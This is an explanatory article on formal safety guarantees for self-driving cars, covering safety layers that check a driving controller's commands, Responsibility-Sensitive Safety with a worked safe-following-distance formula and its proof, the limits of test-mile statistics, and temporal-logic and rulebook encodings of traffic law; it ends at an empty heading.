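# Formal safety guarantees for self-driving cars with optimised controllers

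## Why separate the driving from the safety rules

A formal safety guarantee for a self-driving car is a mathematical proof that the car will never do some precisely described thing, such as run into the vehicle ahead, as long as certain stated assumptions hold. Engineers have long written such proofs for small programs and circuits, but the software of a modern self-driving car is much larger. Much of its behaviour comes from neural networks, which are mathematical functions containing millions or billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples of driving. Developers retrain and replace these networks often.

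One response is to split the software into a large *driving controller*, which decides how the car drives, and a small, separate *safety layer*, which checks the controller's plans or commands and can override them. Only the safety layer then needs a proof.

When a car follows another along a motorway, for example, the driving controller sets how closely it follows, when it overtakes and how gently it slows down, to optimise speed, comfort and progress. The safety layer only has to prevent a rear-end crash. If the driving controller issues a command to accelerate when the gap is already short, the safety layer discards the command and hands the car to a *fallback controller*, a simple program that brakes firmly in lane.

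### From sensors to brakes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, divides the work of a self-driving car into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing, which most engineers call *perception*, turns camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data into an accurate picture of the positions and speeds of surrounding objects. Planning picks a manoeuvre and a path, and acting turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car repeats this cycle many times a second. On the motorway, for example, perception might detect a gap of 80 metres that is closing at two metres per second, the planner might select a lower speed, and the car would close the throttle slightly.

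The safety layer sits inside this cycle. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a version in which a monitor examines each proposal before it reaches the controls, and a selector approves it, rejects it or switches to the fallback. The monitor can fail by letting a dangerous proposal through or by braking unnecessarily. Unnecessary braking is hard to count, because a safe stop does not show that the stop was necessary. A safety layer's *permissiveness* is how much freedom it leaves the car to drive normally.

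Some newer cars combine the stages in an *end-to-end model*, a single neural network that maps sensor data to a driving plan or command. The driving can still be separated from the safety rules, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), with the network proposing trajectories and a separate layer checking them. But that layer still needs the distance to the car ahead, which an end-to-end model may not output, so the distance may have to come from another source.

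### What the proof covers

A proof starts from a *safety specification*, a precise statement of what must never happen. For the motorway, the specification is that the following car never touches the car ahead. Checking this condition while driving is useless, because it holds until well after a crash has become unavoidable. For example, the two cars might be five metres apart, both travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives 0.3 seconds as an example of the delay before a car starts to brake. If the leader brakes and the follower brakes equally hard 0.3 seconds later, the follower needs nine metres more road than the leader but has only five.

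The safety layer therefore needs a stronger condition that is also an *invariant*, meaning that it is true at the start and stays true after every step. A suitable one is that if the fallback controller took over now, the car would stop without touching the leader, however hard the leader braked within a stated limit. Suppose the safety layer runs ten times a second. It allows a proposed command only if the condition is sure to be true at the next check. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over, which can still stop the car in time because the condition is true now. The condition stays true in both cases, so, by induction, a car that starts with enough room never hits the leader.

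A car cannot check this condition directly, because the condition describes the future and the car can measure only the present. Hasuo regards the move from a condition on the future to one on the present as the central feature of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), Mobileye's 2017 formal model of careful driving. RSS replaces the prediction with a minimum distance that the car can compute from current speeds, and pairs it with a *proper response*, the braking that the car must do once the gap is smaller than that distance.

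All the commands that pass the check at a given moment make up the *control envelope*. With 200 metres of clear road, the envelope ranges from full braking to full acceleration. As the gap shrinks, hard acceleration drops out, then gentle acceleration, until only firm braking remains. The driving controller can issue any command inside the envelope, and the proof holds however it selects them.

This approach gives engineers a *conditional guarantee*, which is a proof that the specification holds as long as the listed assumptions about the car, the road and other drivers are true. In the motorway case, the leader must not brake harder than the stated limit, the follower's brakes must deliver the deceleration in the calculation, and the measured gap and speeds must be right. The assumptions exclude some events, such as Hasuo's example of a comet that stops the leader dead. Developers can make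 some assumptions safer by restricting the *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend the system to drive. For example, they need no braking figure for ice if the car stays off icy roads.

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, see the list of assumptions as a strength, since outsiders can inspect it and dispute individual assumptions. They also write that controllers with logical proofs "never go wrong", but this is true only as long as every assumption on the list is true.

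### Proving a rule and proving a network

If engineers could prove that the driving controller itself meets the specification, they would not need a separate part for the safety rules. One obstacle is the number of cases. In a common design, each unit of a neural network passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. Three hundred such units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, about 10⁹⁰, and driving networks have far more than three hundred. Verification tools avoid checking each pattern separately by bounding many at once, and they improve every year, but network size still limits them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare the leading tools on scalability and speed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

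The other obstacle, which Eberhart and colleagues call the modelling problem, would remain even with faster tools. A rigorous proof requires a rigorous definition of everything in it. The motorway rule involves two positions, two speeds and a few limits on braking and delay. A comparable theorem about an end-to-end model would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which camera images contain a car ahead, including a car at dusk, in spray, or half hidden behind a van. Nobody has written that definition, and developers train networks on examples largely because they cannot write it.

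A survey by Guan and colleagues found that formal verification of end-to-end driving is far less developed than benchmark testing, and most public evidence of safety still consists of benchmark scores. The survey covers only open research, so manufacturers may know more than has been published.

The short rule avoids both obstacles. Hasuo proves the car-following case in about a page of school-level mechanics. The proof doesn't refer to the inner workings of the driving controller, so developers can replace the network without changing it. Control engineers had used the same arrangement, called *Simplex architecture*, since the 1990s, with a simple trusted controller backing up a complex one.

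### The argument against test miles

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made their case for a formal model largely by arguing that developers cannot rely on the driving record instead of proofs. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, and judged that society would accept machines only at a rate a thousand times lower, 10⁻⁹ per hour. This target is their own estimate, based on airbags and aviation.

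Now suppose that a system has a true rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times worse than the target, and that its developer tests it for 10⁸ hours. On average such a test produces one fatal accident. The chance that it produces none is

(1 − 10⁻⁸)^(10⁸) ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

So more than a third of the time, a system ten times too dangerous finishes with a clean record, and nothing in that record distinguishes it from a system that never crashes. (The lemma in the 2017 paper establishes only that the chance is at least e⁻², about 14%. The exact figure makes the argument stronger.)

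Testing for a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour takes about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Ten thousand cars driving day and night would need more than eleven years. Even then, a system that just misses the target would have roughly a 37% chance of a clean record, and cutting that chance to 5% takes three times as long. The round figure for human drivers also understates the testing needed, because it is higher than their actual death rate. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which at 30 miles per hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing for a thousandfold improvement on that rate would take about 90 billion miles instead of 30 billion.

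Kalra and Paddock had reached a similar conclusion with less extreme targets in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They calculated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that testing has to start again from zero after a software update, even if only one line of planning code changes, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. They reject simulation for a related reason. A simulator may predict one controller's accident rate very well but be wrong about its successor's, because the new controller might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in ways the simulator does not reproduce.

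### Whether evidence survives an update

The restart depends on the premise that miles driven by one version provide no evidence about the safety of the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assert this premise but do not test it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) examine it quantitatively in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their method, an assessor states a few beliefs about the car before testing, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic starting point consistent with those beliefs.

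The RAND approach requires 275 million miles without a fatality to support, with 95% confidence, the fairly modest claim that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. Waymo's robotaxis had covered about that distance without a human driver by June 2026, under a series of separately approved software releases. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

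Then the developer releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, the 69 million miles carry over in full and the new version needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million new miles, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. Zhao and colleagues trace this seemingly absurd result to the assessor's starting beliefs. The assessor had strong grounds for thinking the old version safe in absolute terms, but has only a weaker, relative belief about the new one.

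A change in driving conditions reduces the value of earlier evidence in a similar way. In a worked example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no riskier than winter driving, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the remaining 10% of doubt limits how much summer testing it can replace. Both sets of figures depend heavily on the beliefs used as inputs, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* leaves software updates to future work.

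Testing therefore doesn't have to start again from zero, but reusing part of the earlier evidence helps little with a target like 10⁻⁹ per hour. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will stay beyond practical testing. With the beliefs assumed in their example, no amount of driving supports a claim stronger than the assessor's original goal.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple, separate safety subsystems, perhaps with no machine learning in them, could also justify strong confidence in an update before road testing. If such a subsystem is mainly responsible for preventing accidents, the accident rate might stay roughly constant when the driving network changes. But they caution that a retrained network makes different mistakes, which the subsystem may be worse at catching. A proof like the motorway one removes that concern for its own specification, because it covers every command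 the driving controller could issue, including those from a network that nobody has trained yet.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Test driving can at best give a statistical guarantee that, with a stated confidence, this version's accident rate on similar roads is below some number. Its great merit is that it covers crashes from any cause, including those no engineer had thought of. A conditional guarantee covers only one specification, but it needs no test miles and stays valid when developers replace the driving controller. It doesn't give an accident rate. If the car ahead brakes harder than the theorem assumes once in every 100,000 hours on real motorways, the self-driving car may crash even though the theorem is correct. Someone still has to estimate how often the assumptions fail, which is also a statistical problem, though it may be easier than counting deaths.

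Separating the driving from the safety rules also has drawbacks. Guan and colleagues warn that too strict a monitor can leave a car frozen or barely making progress, while too lax a monitor filters out very little, and they regard where to set the boundary as an open research question. Hasuo notes that engineers must derive each RSS rule for a particular driving scenario, that the number of scenarios is huge, and that outside the covered ones safety depends on the driving controller's best effort. Preventing a rear-end crash on a motorway is about the easiest case. Engineers still have to establish which other properties of driving they can guarantee separately, and how much speed, comfort and progress the car would lose.

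## A safe following distance that can be proved

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a busy motorway with other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If the vehicles alongside swerve inwards, the car cannot avoid a crash by braking, accelerating or steering. The researchers call an action *absolutely safe* if no accident can follow it at any later time, so a car in this position has no absolutely safe action. Forbidding the car from ever getting into this position would mean keeping it parked, because driving on any motorway with more than two lanes leads to it.

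RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will never cause a crash and will drive carefully enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. This requires a definition of causing a crash. The law has a loose one in the *duty of care*, the principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, and the answer changes over time. RSS is an attempt to write one interpretation of this duty as formulas.

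### Three aims and five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three aims for the formulas, one of which was that the formulas be *sound*, meaning that they agree with how people interpret the duty of care. As a further test of soundness, the researchers wanted to prove what they call utopia, which is that there would be no crashes if every road user followed RSS.

The formulas should also be *useful*, so that a car obeying them can still drive with some agility. Some interpretations of careful driving are too strict to allow this. If being careful meant never affecting anyone else, a car could change lanes only into a gap long enough that nobody behind had to slow down. In dense traffic, it would wait indefinitely and hold up everyone behind it.

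Finally, the formulas should be *efficiently verifiable*, so that engineers can prove that a car complies with them. This is difficult because a harmless-looking action can lead much later to a crash that is the car's fault, which the inventors call a butterfly effect. Ruling out these effects directly would mean examining every possible future. RSS avoids this by using rules that allow a proof by induction, which deals with one short stretch of driving at a time.

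The formulas express five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Never cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Take extra care wherever something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without causing another.

Nobody can prove anything about rules as loose as these. To make the first one precise, RSS replaces it with a distance in metres.

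### Deriving the distance

Two cars drive in the same direction on a single-lane road. The distance between them is safe if the rear car can still stop without touching the front car in the worst case that the rule allows for. Six quantities describe that case:

- v_r and v_f are the present speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake.
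- a is the hardest that the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will apply after the delay.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rule allows for in the front car.

In the worst case, the front car starts braking at b_max, and the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time before braking at only b_min. The worst case includes acceleration because the driving controller might be about to overtake when the car ahead brakes. Hasuo notes that the rule doesn't specify what the rear car does during the delay, and that accelerating as hard as possible is the worst thing it could do.

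A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2·b). The front car therefore stops after v_f²/(2·b_max). The rear car first covers v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 during the delay, which brings it to a speed of v_r + a·ρ. It then needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The initial gap has to cover the difference between the two totals:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

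The formula takes the maximum with zero because the rest of it is negative when the front car is much faster than the rear one. Any gap is then enough.

So far the derivation compares only where the cars stop, but they might touch earlier, while both are moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by comparing the cars' speeds. If the speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on, because the proof assumes b_min is smaller than b_max. So once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start, when the cars are apart, or at the end, which the formula covers.

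### The distance in numbers

Take both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the half-second delay the rear car covers 15.375 metres and speeds up to 31.5 m/s. It needs a further 99.225 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 56.25 metres. The minimum distance is

15 + 0.375 + 99.225 − 56.25 = 58.35 metres.

At 30 m/s the car covers this distance in 1.9 seconds, which is close to the two-second rule that many learner drivers know. Mobileye describes that rule as a way for people to keep a safe distance without calculating speeds, reaction times and braking. A computer can calculate them, and the safe distance varies considerably with the circumstances.

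| Rear car at 30 m/s | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Front car at 30 m/s, values as above | 58.35 m | 1.9 s |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 84.15 m | 2.8 s |
| Front car at 20 m/s instead of 30 m/s | 89.6 m | 3.0 s |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 114.6 m | 3.8 s |

An extra half second of response time adds 25.8 metres. The car would cover 15 of those metres in half a second at its original speed. Most of the rest comes from the car accelerating for longer, so that it starts braking from 33 m/s instead of 31.5 m/s.

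If the front car's braking has no limit, the last term of the formula disappears and the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. That would cover a front car that stops dead, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the limit, b_max. Raising it makes the model sounder, because fewer real events fall outside it, but also less useful.

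*VLM-CASE* (2026) keeps the formula's structure but lowers the rear car's braking value on slippery surfaces and adds a margin that grows with speed and with poor visibility. If a wet road limits braking to about 3.9 m/s² (a friction coefficient of 0.4), the safe distance rises from 58.35 metres to about 86, before any margin for visibility.

A car can follow at less than the minimum distance without crashing, because the formula assumes events that rarely coincide: the leader brakes hard while the follower accelerates, responds late and then brakes only moderately. If the follower held its speed for the half second and then braked as hard as the leader, 15 metres would be enough. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenes for testing, treats this caution as desirable in a deployed car but unhelpful in a search for near-crashes, so it replaces the RSS distance with one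 closer to the physical limit.

### The proper response and the proof

When the gap falls below the minimum distance, RSS classes the situation as *dangerous*, and the rear car must make a proper response. During the response time ρ, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder for as long as the situation stays dangerous. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must not set off again.

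Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. Their proof divides the journey into stretches and shows that each one starts with a safe gap and contains no collision.

The first stretch begins when the rear car sets off. The gap must be safe at that moment, because a stationary car is not allowed to set off in a dangerous situation, and a car that has not yet moved cannot have hit anyone.

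Suppose the gap is safe at some later moment. If it stays safe from then on, the cars cannot collide, because the gap must become unsafe before they touch. Otherwise there is a first moment at which it becomes unsafe. On a single lane the gap and the speeds change smoothly, so at that moment the gap equals the minimum distance and the derivation above applies. If the rear car carries out the proper response from then on, it can stop without a collision whatever the front car does within its limit.

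The dangerous period can then end in two ways. The gap may become safe again, perhaps because the front car has sped up, and a new stretch begins there. Or the rear car may come to a full stop. It may set off again only when the gap is safe, and the new stretch begins when it does. Either way, the new stretch starts with a safe gap and no collision so far, so the same reasoning applies to it and to every later stretch of the journey.

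During the response, the gap stays at least as large as the distance the formula gives for the response time the car has left. The simpler condition "the gap is at least d" is not an invariant, because d uses the full response time and the condition can become false. In the worked example, suppose that the front car brakes as hard as it can when the gap is exactly 58.35 metres. Half a second later, the front car has slowed to 26 m/s, the rear car has sped up to 31.5 m/s and the gap is about 57 metres. The ordinary formula now gives 82.8 metres, so the rear car is almost 26 metres short of a safe distance. But the rear car has used up its delay and is starting to brake, and with ρ = 0 the formula gives 57 metres, which is exactly the gap.

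### One car at a time

A car's neighbours all affect one another, so a planner that tried to work out every combination of what they might do would soon face too many cases. RSS avoids this by looking at each neighbour separately, so twenty neighbours require only twenty short calculations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call these *star-shape calculations* because they link the car to each neighbour but never link the neighbours to each other. In the car-following rule, each vehicle ahead sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car must stay within the lowest limit. If one vehicle requires braking at 5 m/s² or more and another only forbids acceleration above 3 m/s², braking at 5 m/s² satisfies both.

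This works only because the limits all point in the same direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that it would fail if a car also had to speed up a little whenever somebody approached fast from behind, even though that rule looks reasonable. A car with a braking vehicle in front and a fast one behind would then have to slow down and speed up at once. Resolving such conflicts would mean considering all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and a different kind of proof.

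Under the actual rule, the car's only duty towards the car behind is not to brake harder than b_max. In the example b_max is 8 m/s², and the duty towards the car in front never requires braking harder than 5 m/s², so the car can always meet both duties.

### Sideways distances

RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. In the worst case, two neighbouring cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways until neither is moving sideways. The distance is safe if they would still end up at least a small fixed distance apart. Since every car sways a little within its lane, the definition ignores very small sideways movements.

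Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so RSS calls a situation dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars in the same lane are always too close sideways, so the danger begins when the lengthways distance becomes unsafe, and the rear car must brake. Cars travelling side by side are always too close lengthways, so the danger begins when one drifts too close to the other, and that car must stop drifting.

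This also defines reckless cutting in. If a car pulls in 70 metres ahead of another, with both at 30 m/s and the values above, the lengthways distance is safe and the rear car must keep it safe. If it pulls in only 40 metres ahead, the lengthways distance is unsafe from the start. The situation becomes dangerous when the sideways distance also becomes unsafe, and the car cutting in has the duty to stop.

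If the other driver ignores that duty, the fifth rule applies. The car must brake, steer away or both if this would avoid the crash without breaking its duties towards anyone else. In Mobileye's example, an object suddenly appears and the car veers into the next lane to miss it, although it would normally have to stay in its own. This part of RSS is closer to best effort than to a guarantee, because the car has to act only if a suitable manoeuvre exists, and it judges this by simply predicting that the other driver will carry on as before.

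Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include the sideways rules to extend the induction to roads with several lanes, and prove that no collisions occur if every car responds properly. But at junctions and merging roads, the limits can conflict where two routes of different shapes overlap. A car may have to keep straight along the first route because of one neighbour and follow the bend of the second because of another. RSS needs further definitions for these cases, based on who has priority.

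### A question about the future

According to Hasuo, every RSS rule, like the car-following one, consists of a condition, A, and a proper response. The condition may mention only the present state, such as the current speeds and gap. The proof must show that if A is true and the car begins the proper response now, no collision will follow. Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, explains the condition as "You can still escape if A is true".

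In the worked example, the condition is a gap of more than 58.35 metres. The car can check this many times a second, so the condition can also be used to trigger a handover to a fallback controller.

A car can use many such rules together. Hasuo proves that the car will not collide if, at every moment, it either meets the condition of at least one rule or is carrying out a proper response that it began while the matching condition was true. Engineers can add rules later, and the proofs of the old ones still hold.

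*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) divides the claim that an RSS car is safe into a lemma and an assumption. The lemma is that there are no collisions if all vehicles comply with the RSS rules, and the assumption is that they do comply. Only the lemma has been proved mathematically. Each car must follow the rules because the others rely on it to do so. If two cars crash, at least one of them must have broken a rule, which is why RSS also appeals to people who have to settle liability.

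The promise never to cause a crash therefore depends on whether people accept RSS's account of who is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a case where two cars are slowly climbing a hill when the front one starts to roll backwards and they collide. A rule that always blames the rear car would get this wrong. Hasuo proves as a theorem that the car-following distance is safe, but argues only informally that a car keeping that distance has behaved responsibly, because the five common-sense rules have no exact definition.

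### Proving that the car gets there

The original RSS rules do not guarantee progress. A car that has stopped permanently in its lane still obeys the following-distance rule. This is a problem when a self-driving car has to pull over, for example because it is about to leave its operational design domain. Hasuo gives the example of a car that must cross a lane of moving traffic and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. If it reacts only to the nearest danger, it may brake for one car after another and pass the place without changing lanes.

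*Goal-aware RSS*, which Hasuo and colleagues developed, also requires the car to have reached its goal by the end of the proper response. The proofs become much longer, since a pull-over involves several manoeuvres and several other cars. To keep them manageable, the group adapted Floyd–Hoare logic, which computer scientists have used since the 1960s to prove programs correct. Its basic statement is a triple, {A} α {B}, which means that if A is true before program α runs, B is true afterwards. For example, {x > 2} x := x + 1 {x > 3} means that if x is greater than 2 before the program adds 1 to it, x is greater than 3 afterwards.

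The adapted version, *differential Floyd–Hoare logic* or dFHL, lets programs contain differential equations, so they can describe continuous motion such as braking. It also adds a fourth part to the statement, giving the *Hoare quadruple* {A} α {B} : S, which Eberhart and colleagues also use. S is a condition that must be true the whole time α is running. An ordinary program only has to end with the right answer, but a car must also avoid collisions along the way. For car following, A is that the gap exceeds the minimum distance, α is the proper response, B is that both cars have stopped, and S is that the rear car is still behind the front one. The quadruple also requires α to finish, so a car that waits for ever does not satisfy it.

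The logic lets engineers build a long proof from short ones. If {A} α {B} and {B} β {C} are both true, then doing α followed by β leads from A to C. Hasuo's method uses this rule to work backwards from the goal. Suppose that the car reaches the shoulder at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop, so the condition for the last stage is that the stopping place is at least 40 metres away. If moving onto the shoulder takes four seconds at a steady 20 m/s, that stage covers 80 metres, so it must begin at least 120 metres away. An earlier lane change of the same length must begin at least 200 metres away. The conditions for every stage also include safe distances to nearby cars.

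The car often has more than one way to do this. It might speed up and merge ahead of a vehicle in the next lane, at the risk of going too fast to stop in time, or slow down and merge behind it. The method works out a condition for each option. The finished rule's condition is that at least one of these is true, and the proper response is to take an option whose condition is true.

Hasuo compares a driving controller on its own, under the original RSS rule, and under the goal-aware rule in two simulated scenes. In one scene, the controller on its own cut in dangerously. The original rule prevented that, but the car never reached the shoulder. Under the goal-aware rule, the car braked, merged behind the other vehicle and stopped where it should. In the other scene, all three reached the shoulder safely, but only the goal-aware rule made the car accelerate and merge in front, which was quicker.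 The two scenes show that a stricter proof can lead to bolder driving, but not how often it would.

The guarantee of arriving is also weaker than the guarantee of not crashing. The pull-over proof assumes that the other cars hold their speeds, which real drivers often don't. If one speeds up or slows down, the self-driving car may miss its stopping place. A separate safety layer that enforces the ordinary following distance can still prevent a collision by giving up on reaching that place and braking.

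Junctions need their own rules. Haydon and colleagues cite a test in the driving simulator CARLA, whose autopilot behaved dangerously at an intersection even though RSS software was supervising it. They attribute this to the rule in use, which was essentially the car-following rule and did not address crossing traffic. Their own method covers a car turning across an oncoming vehicle. Engineers describe each vehicle separately and choose a proper response, and an algorithm then finds a condition under which that response is safe. In their simulations, the resulting rule prevented collisions without being overly cautious.

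## Which rules are guaranteed and who sets their limits

A driver has to obey many rules besides keeping a safe distance from the car in front. Traffic law also covers solid lines, school buses, junctions and directions from police officers. A developer must decide which of these rules to guarantee through the safety layer and which to leave to the driving controller. No standard lists criteria for this choice, but the car-following proof suggests five:

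1. Breaking the rule can cause severe harm. Every guaranteed rule takes some freedom away from the driving controller, which is hard to justify for a rule about parking close to the kerb.
2. The rule has a precise meaning.
3. The car can check the rule from quantities that it measures, such as distances and speeds.
4. The car can always obey the rule. A proof by induction needs at least one permitted command at every step.
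5. The rule is compatible with the other guaranteed rules, so the car never has to break one to obey another.

| Rule | Severe harm | Precise | Measurable | Always possible | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a safe start | Yes |
| Stopping for a school bus | Yes | Yes | If the car recognises the signals | Only with room to stop | Mostly |
| Yielding at a junction | Yes | Once someone picks a number | Mostly | Yes, before entering | Mostly |
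| Police hand signals | Sometimes | No | Poorly | Usually | No |

The school-bus rule comes close to passing. Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop before reaching a school bus that has stopped for students with its red signals on. They must wait until the bus moves off, its driver waves them on or the signals are turned off. The rule is clear, but the car has to recognise flashing lights and a folding stop sign, which is harder than measuring a gap.

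Obeying the rule is also sometimes impossible. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a response time of half a second and braking of 5 m/s², a car needs 30 metres to stop. If the red lights come on when the car is 20 metres from the bus, it can't stop in time. A provable version of the rule would therefore apply only while the car still has room to stop.

Mobileye uses yielding at a junction as an example of a decision on which reasonable people can disagree. One person may think it safer to yield, and another may think it safer to go and keep traffic moving. Engineers can make the rule precise by letting the car enter only if a driver with priority could still stop short of the junction without braking harder than a set limit. If that driver is travelling at 15 m/s and takes a second to react, their car must be at least 71 metres away under a limit of 2 m/s², but only 43 metres away under a limit of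 4 m/s². Both distances come from the same formula, which provides no basis for choosing between the two limits.

Hand signals are the hardest of the four to guarantee because officers improvise them and the car must also work out who is an officer. The signals are meant to override other rules, such as stopping at a red light. A guarantee never to cross a red light would therefore need an exception for officers, and it would be only as reliable as the car's ability to tell an officer from a bystander. A developer could avoid relying on that ability by having the car obey any apparent signal to stop, but treat a signal to go as permission to move only if its collision rules allow it. The drawback is that anyone could stop the car by raising a hand.

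### Traffic law as logic

Before a computer can check a rule, somebody has to write it in a formal language. Many researchers use *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The Texas school-bus law needs three statements:

- B: a school bus with active signals has stopped ahead, and the car has room to stop before reaching it.
- P: the car is passing the bus.
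- R: the bus has moved off, its driver has waved the car on, or the signals are off.

The rule is then

G (B → (¬P W R))

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and W means "until". From any moment when B is true, the car must not pass the bus until R is true. Speeding up until it no longer has room to stop does not exempt the car, because the requirement began earlier. W is a "weak" until, so the rule can be met even if R never becomes true. The ordinary "until" of temporal logic would also require the bus to release the traffic eventually, which the car cannot control.

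The rule for a stop sign has a similar formula, but the car's duty ends once it has halted. A car that halts for a school bus, waits five seconds and drives past while the red lights are still flashing would have satisfied a stop-sign rule, but it breaks the school-bus rule as soon as it starts to pass.

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger, Mayer and colleagues, 2020) translates German motorway rules in this way. Its following-distance rule makes an exception when another vehicle has just cut in front of the car, giving the car a set time to restore the gap.

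Some legal wording is much harder to translate. German law forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason when others are behind them. A computer can easily measure hard braking, but a list of compelling reasons would have to include a child, a loose wheel, smoke from the engine and many things that nobody has thought of. Mobileye raises the same problem with laws that require people to drive according to road conditions. Engineers can replace such phrases with numbers or lists, but the result is their own interpretation, and a court may disagree.

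### When the rules conflict

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule and still make progress. Suppose a van has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, leaving very little room to pass within the lane. Crossing the line is illegal, but most human drivers would wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and go round.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, 2019) proposes handling such cases with a *rulebook*, a set of rules with a ranking. Each rule gives every possible plan a score, which is zero if the plan obeys the rule and rises with the seriousness of the violation. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Developers can leave two rules unranked relative to each other when nobody can say which matters more,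 but then some pairs of plans can't be ranked either.

For the broken-down van, suppose the developers choose four rules, from most to least important: keep a safe distance from oncoming traffic, stay a metre clear of obstacles, do not wait behind a stationary obstacle for more than 30 seconds, and do not cross a solid line. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Plan | Shortfall in distance to oncoming car | Shortfall in clearance | Waiting beyond 30 s | Time across the line |
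|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 25 m | 0 | 0 | 6 s |
| Squeeze past in lane | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 | 0 |
| Wait ten minutes for a tow truck | 0 | 0 | 570 s | 0 |
| Cross once the oncoming car has gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 s |

The planner compares the plans one column at a time, starting from the left. The first column rules out the plan to cross immediately, the second rules out squeezing past, and the third rules out the long wait. The car therefore lets the oncoming car pass and then crosses the line, breaking only the least important rule. Researchers call this *minimum-violation planning*.

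The outcome depends heavily on the ranking. If the developers swapped the last two rules, the car would wait behind the van for ten minutes. If they replaced the 30-second rule with a general preference for progress and still ranked it above the solid-line rule, the car would cross solid lines to overtake slow tractors.

A rule cannot be guaranteed if another rule can outrank it, because the car will then break the lower-ranked one in some situations. The safety layer can therefore enforce only the top-ranked rules, and only those that the car can always obey together. In the van example, it would enforce the distance to oncoming traffic and leave the solid-line rule to the driving controller.

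### The school-bus violations

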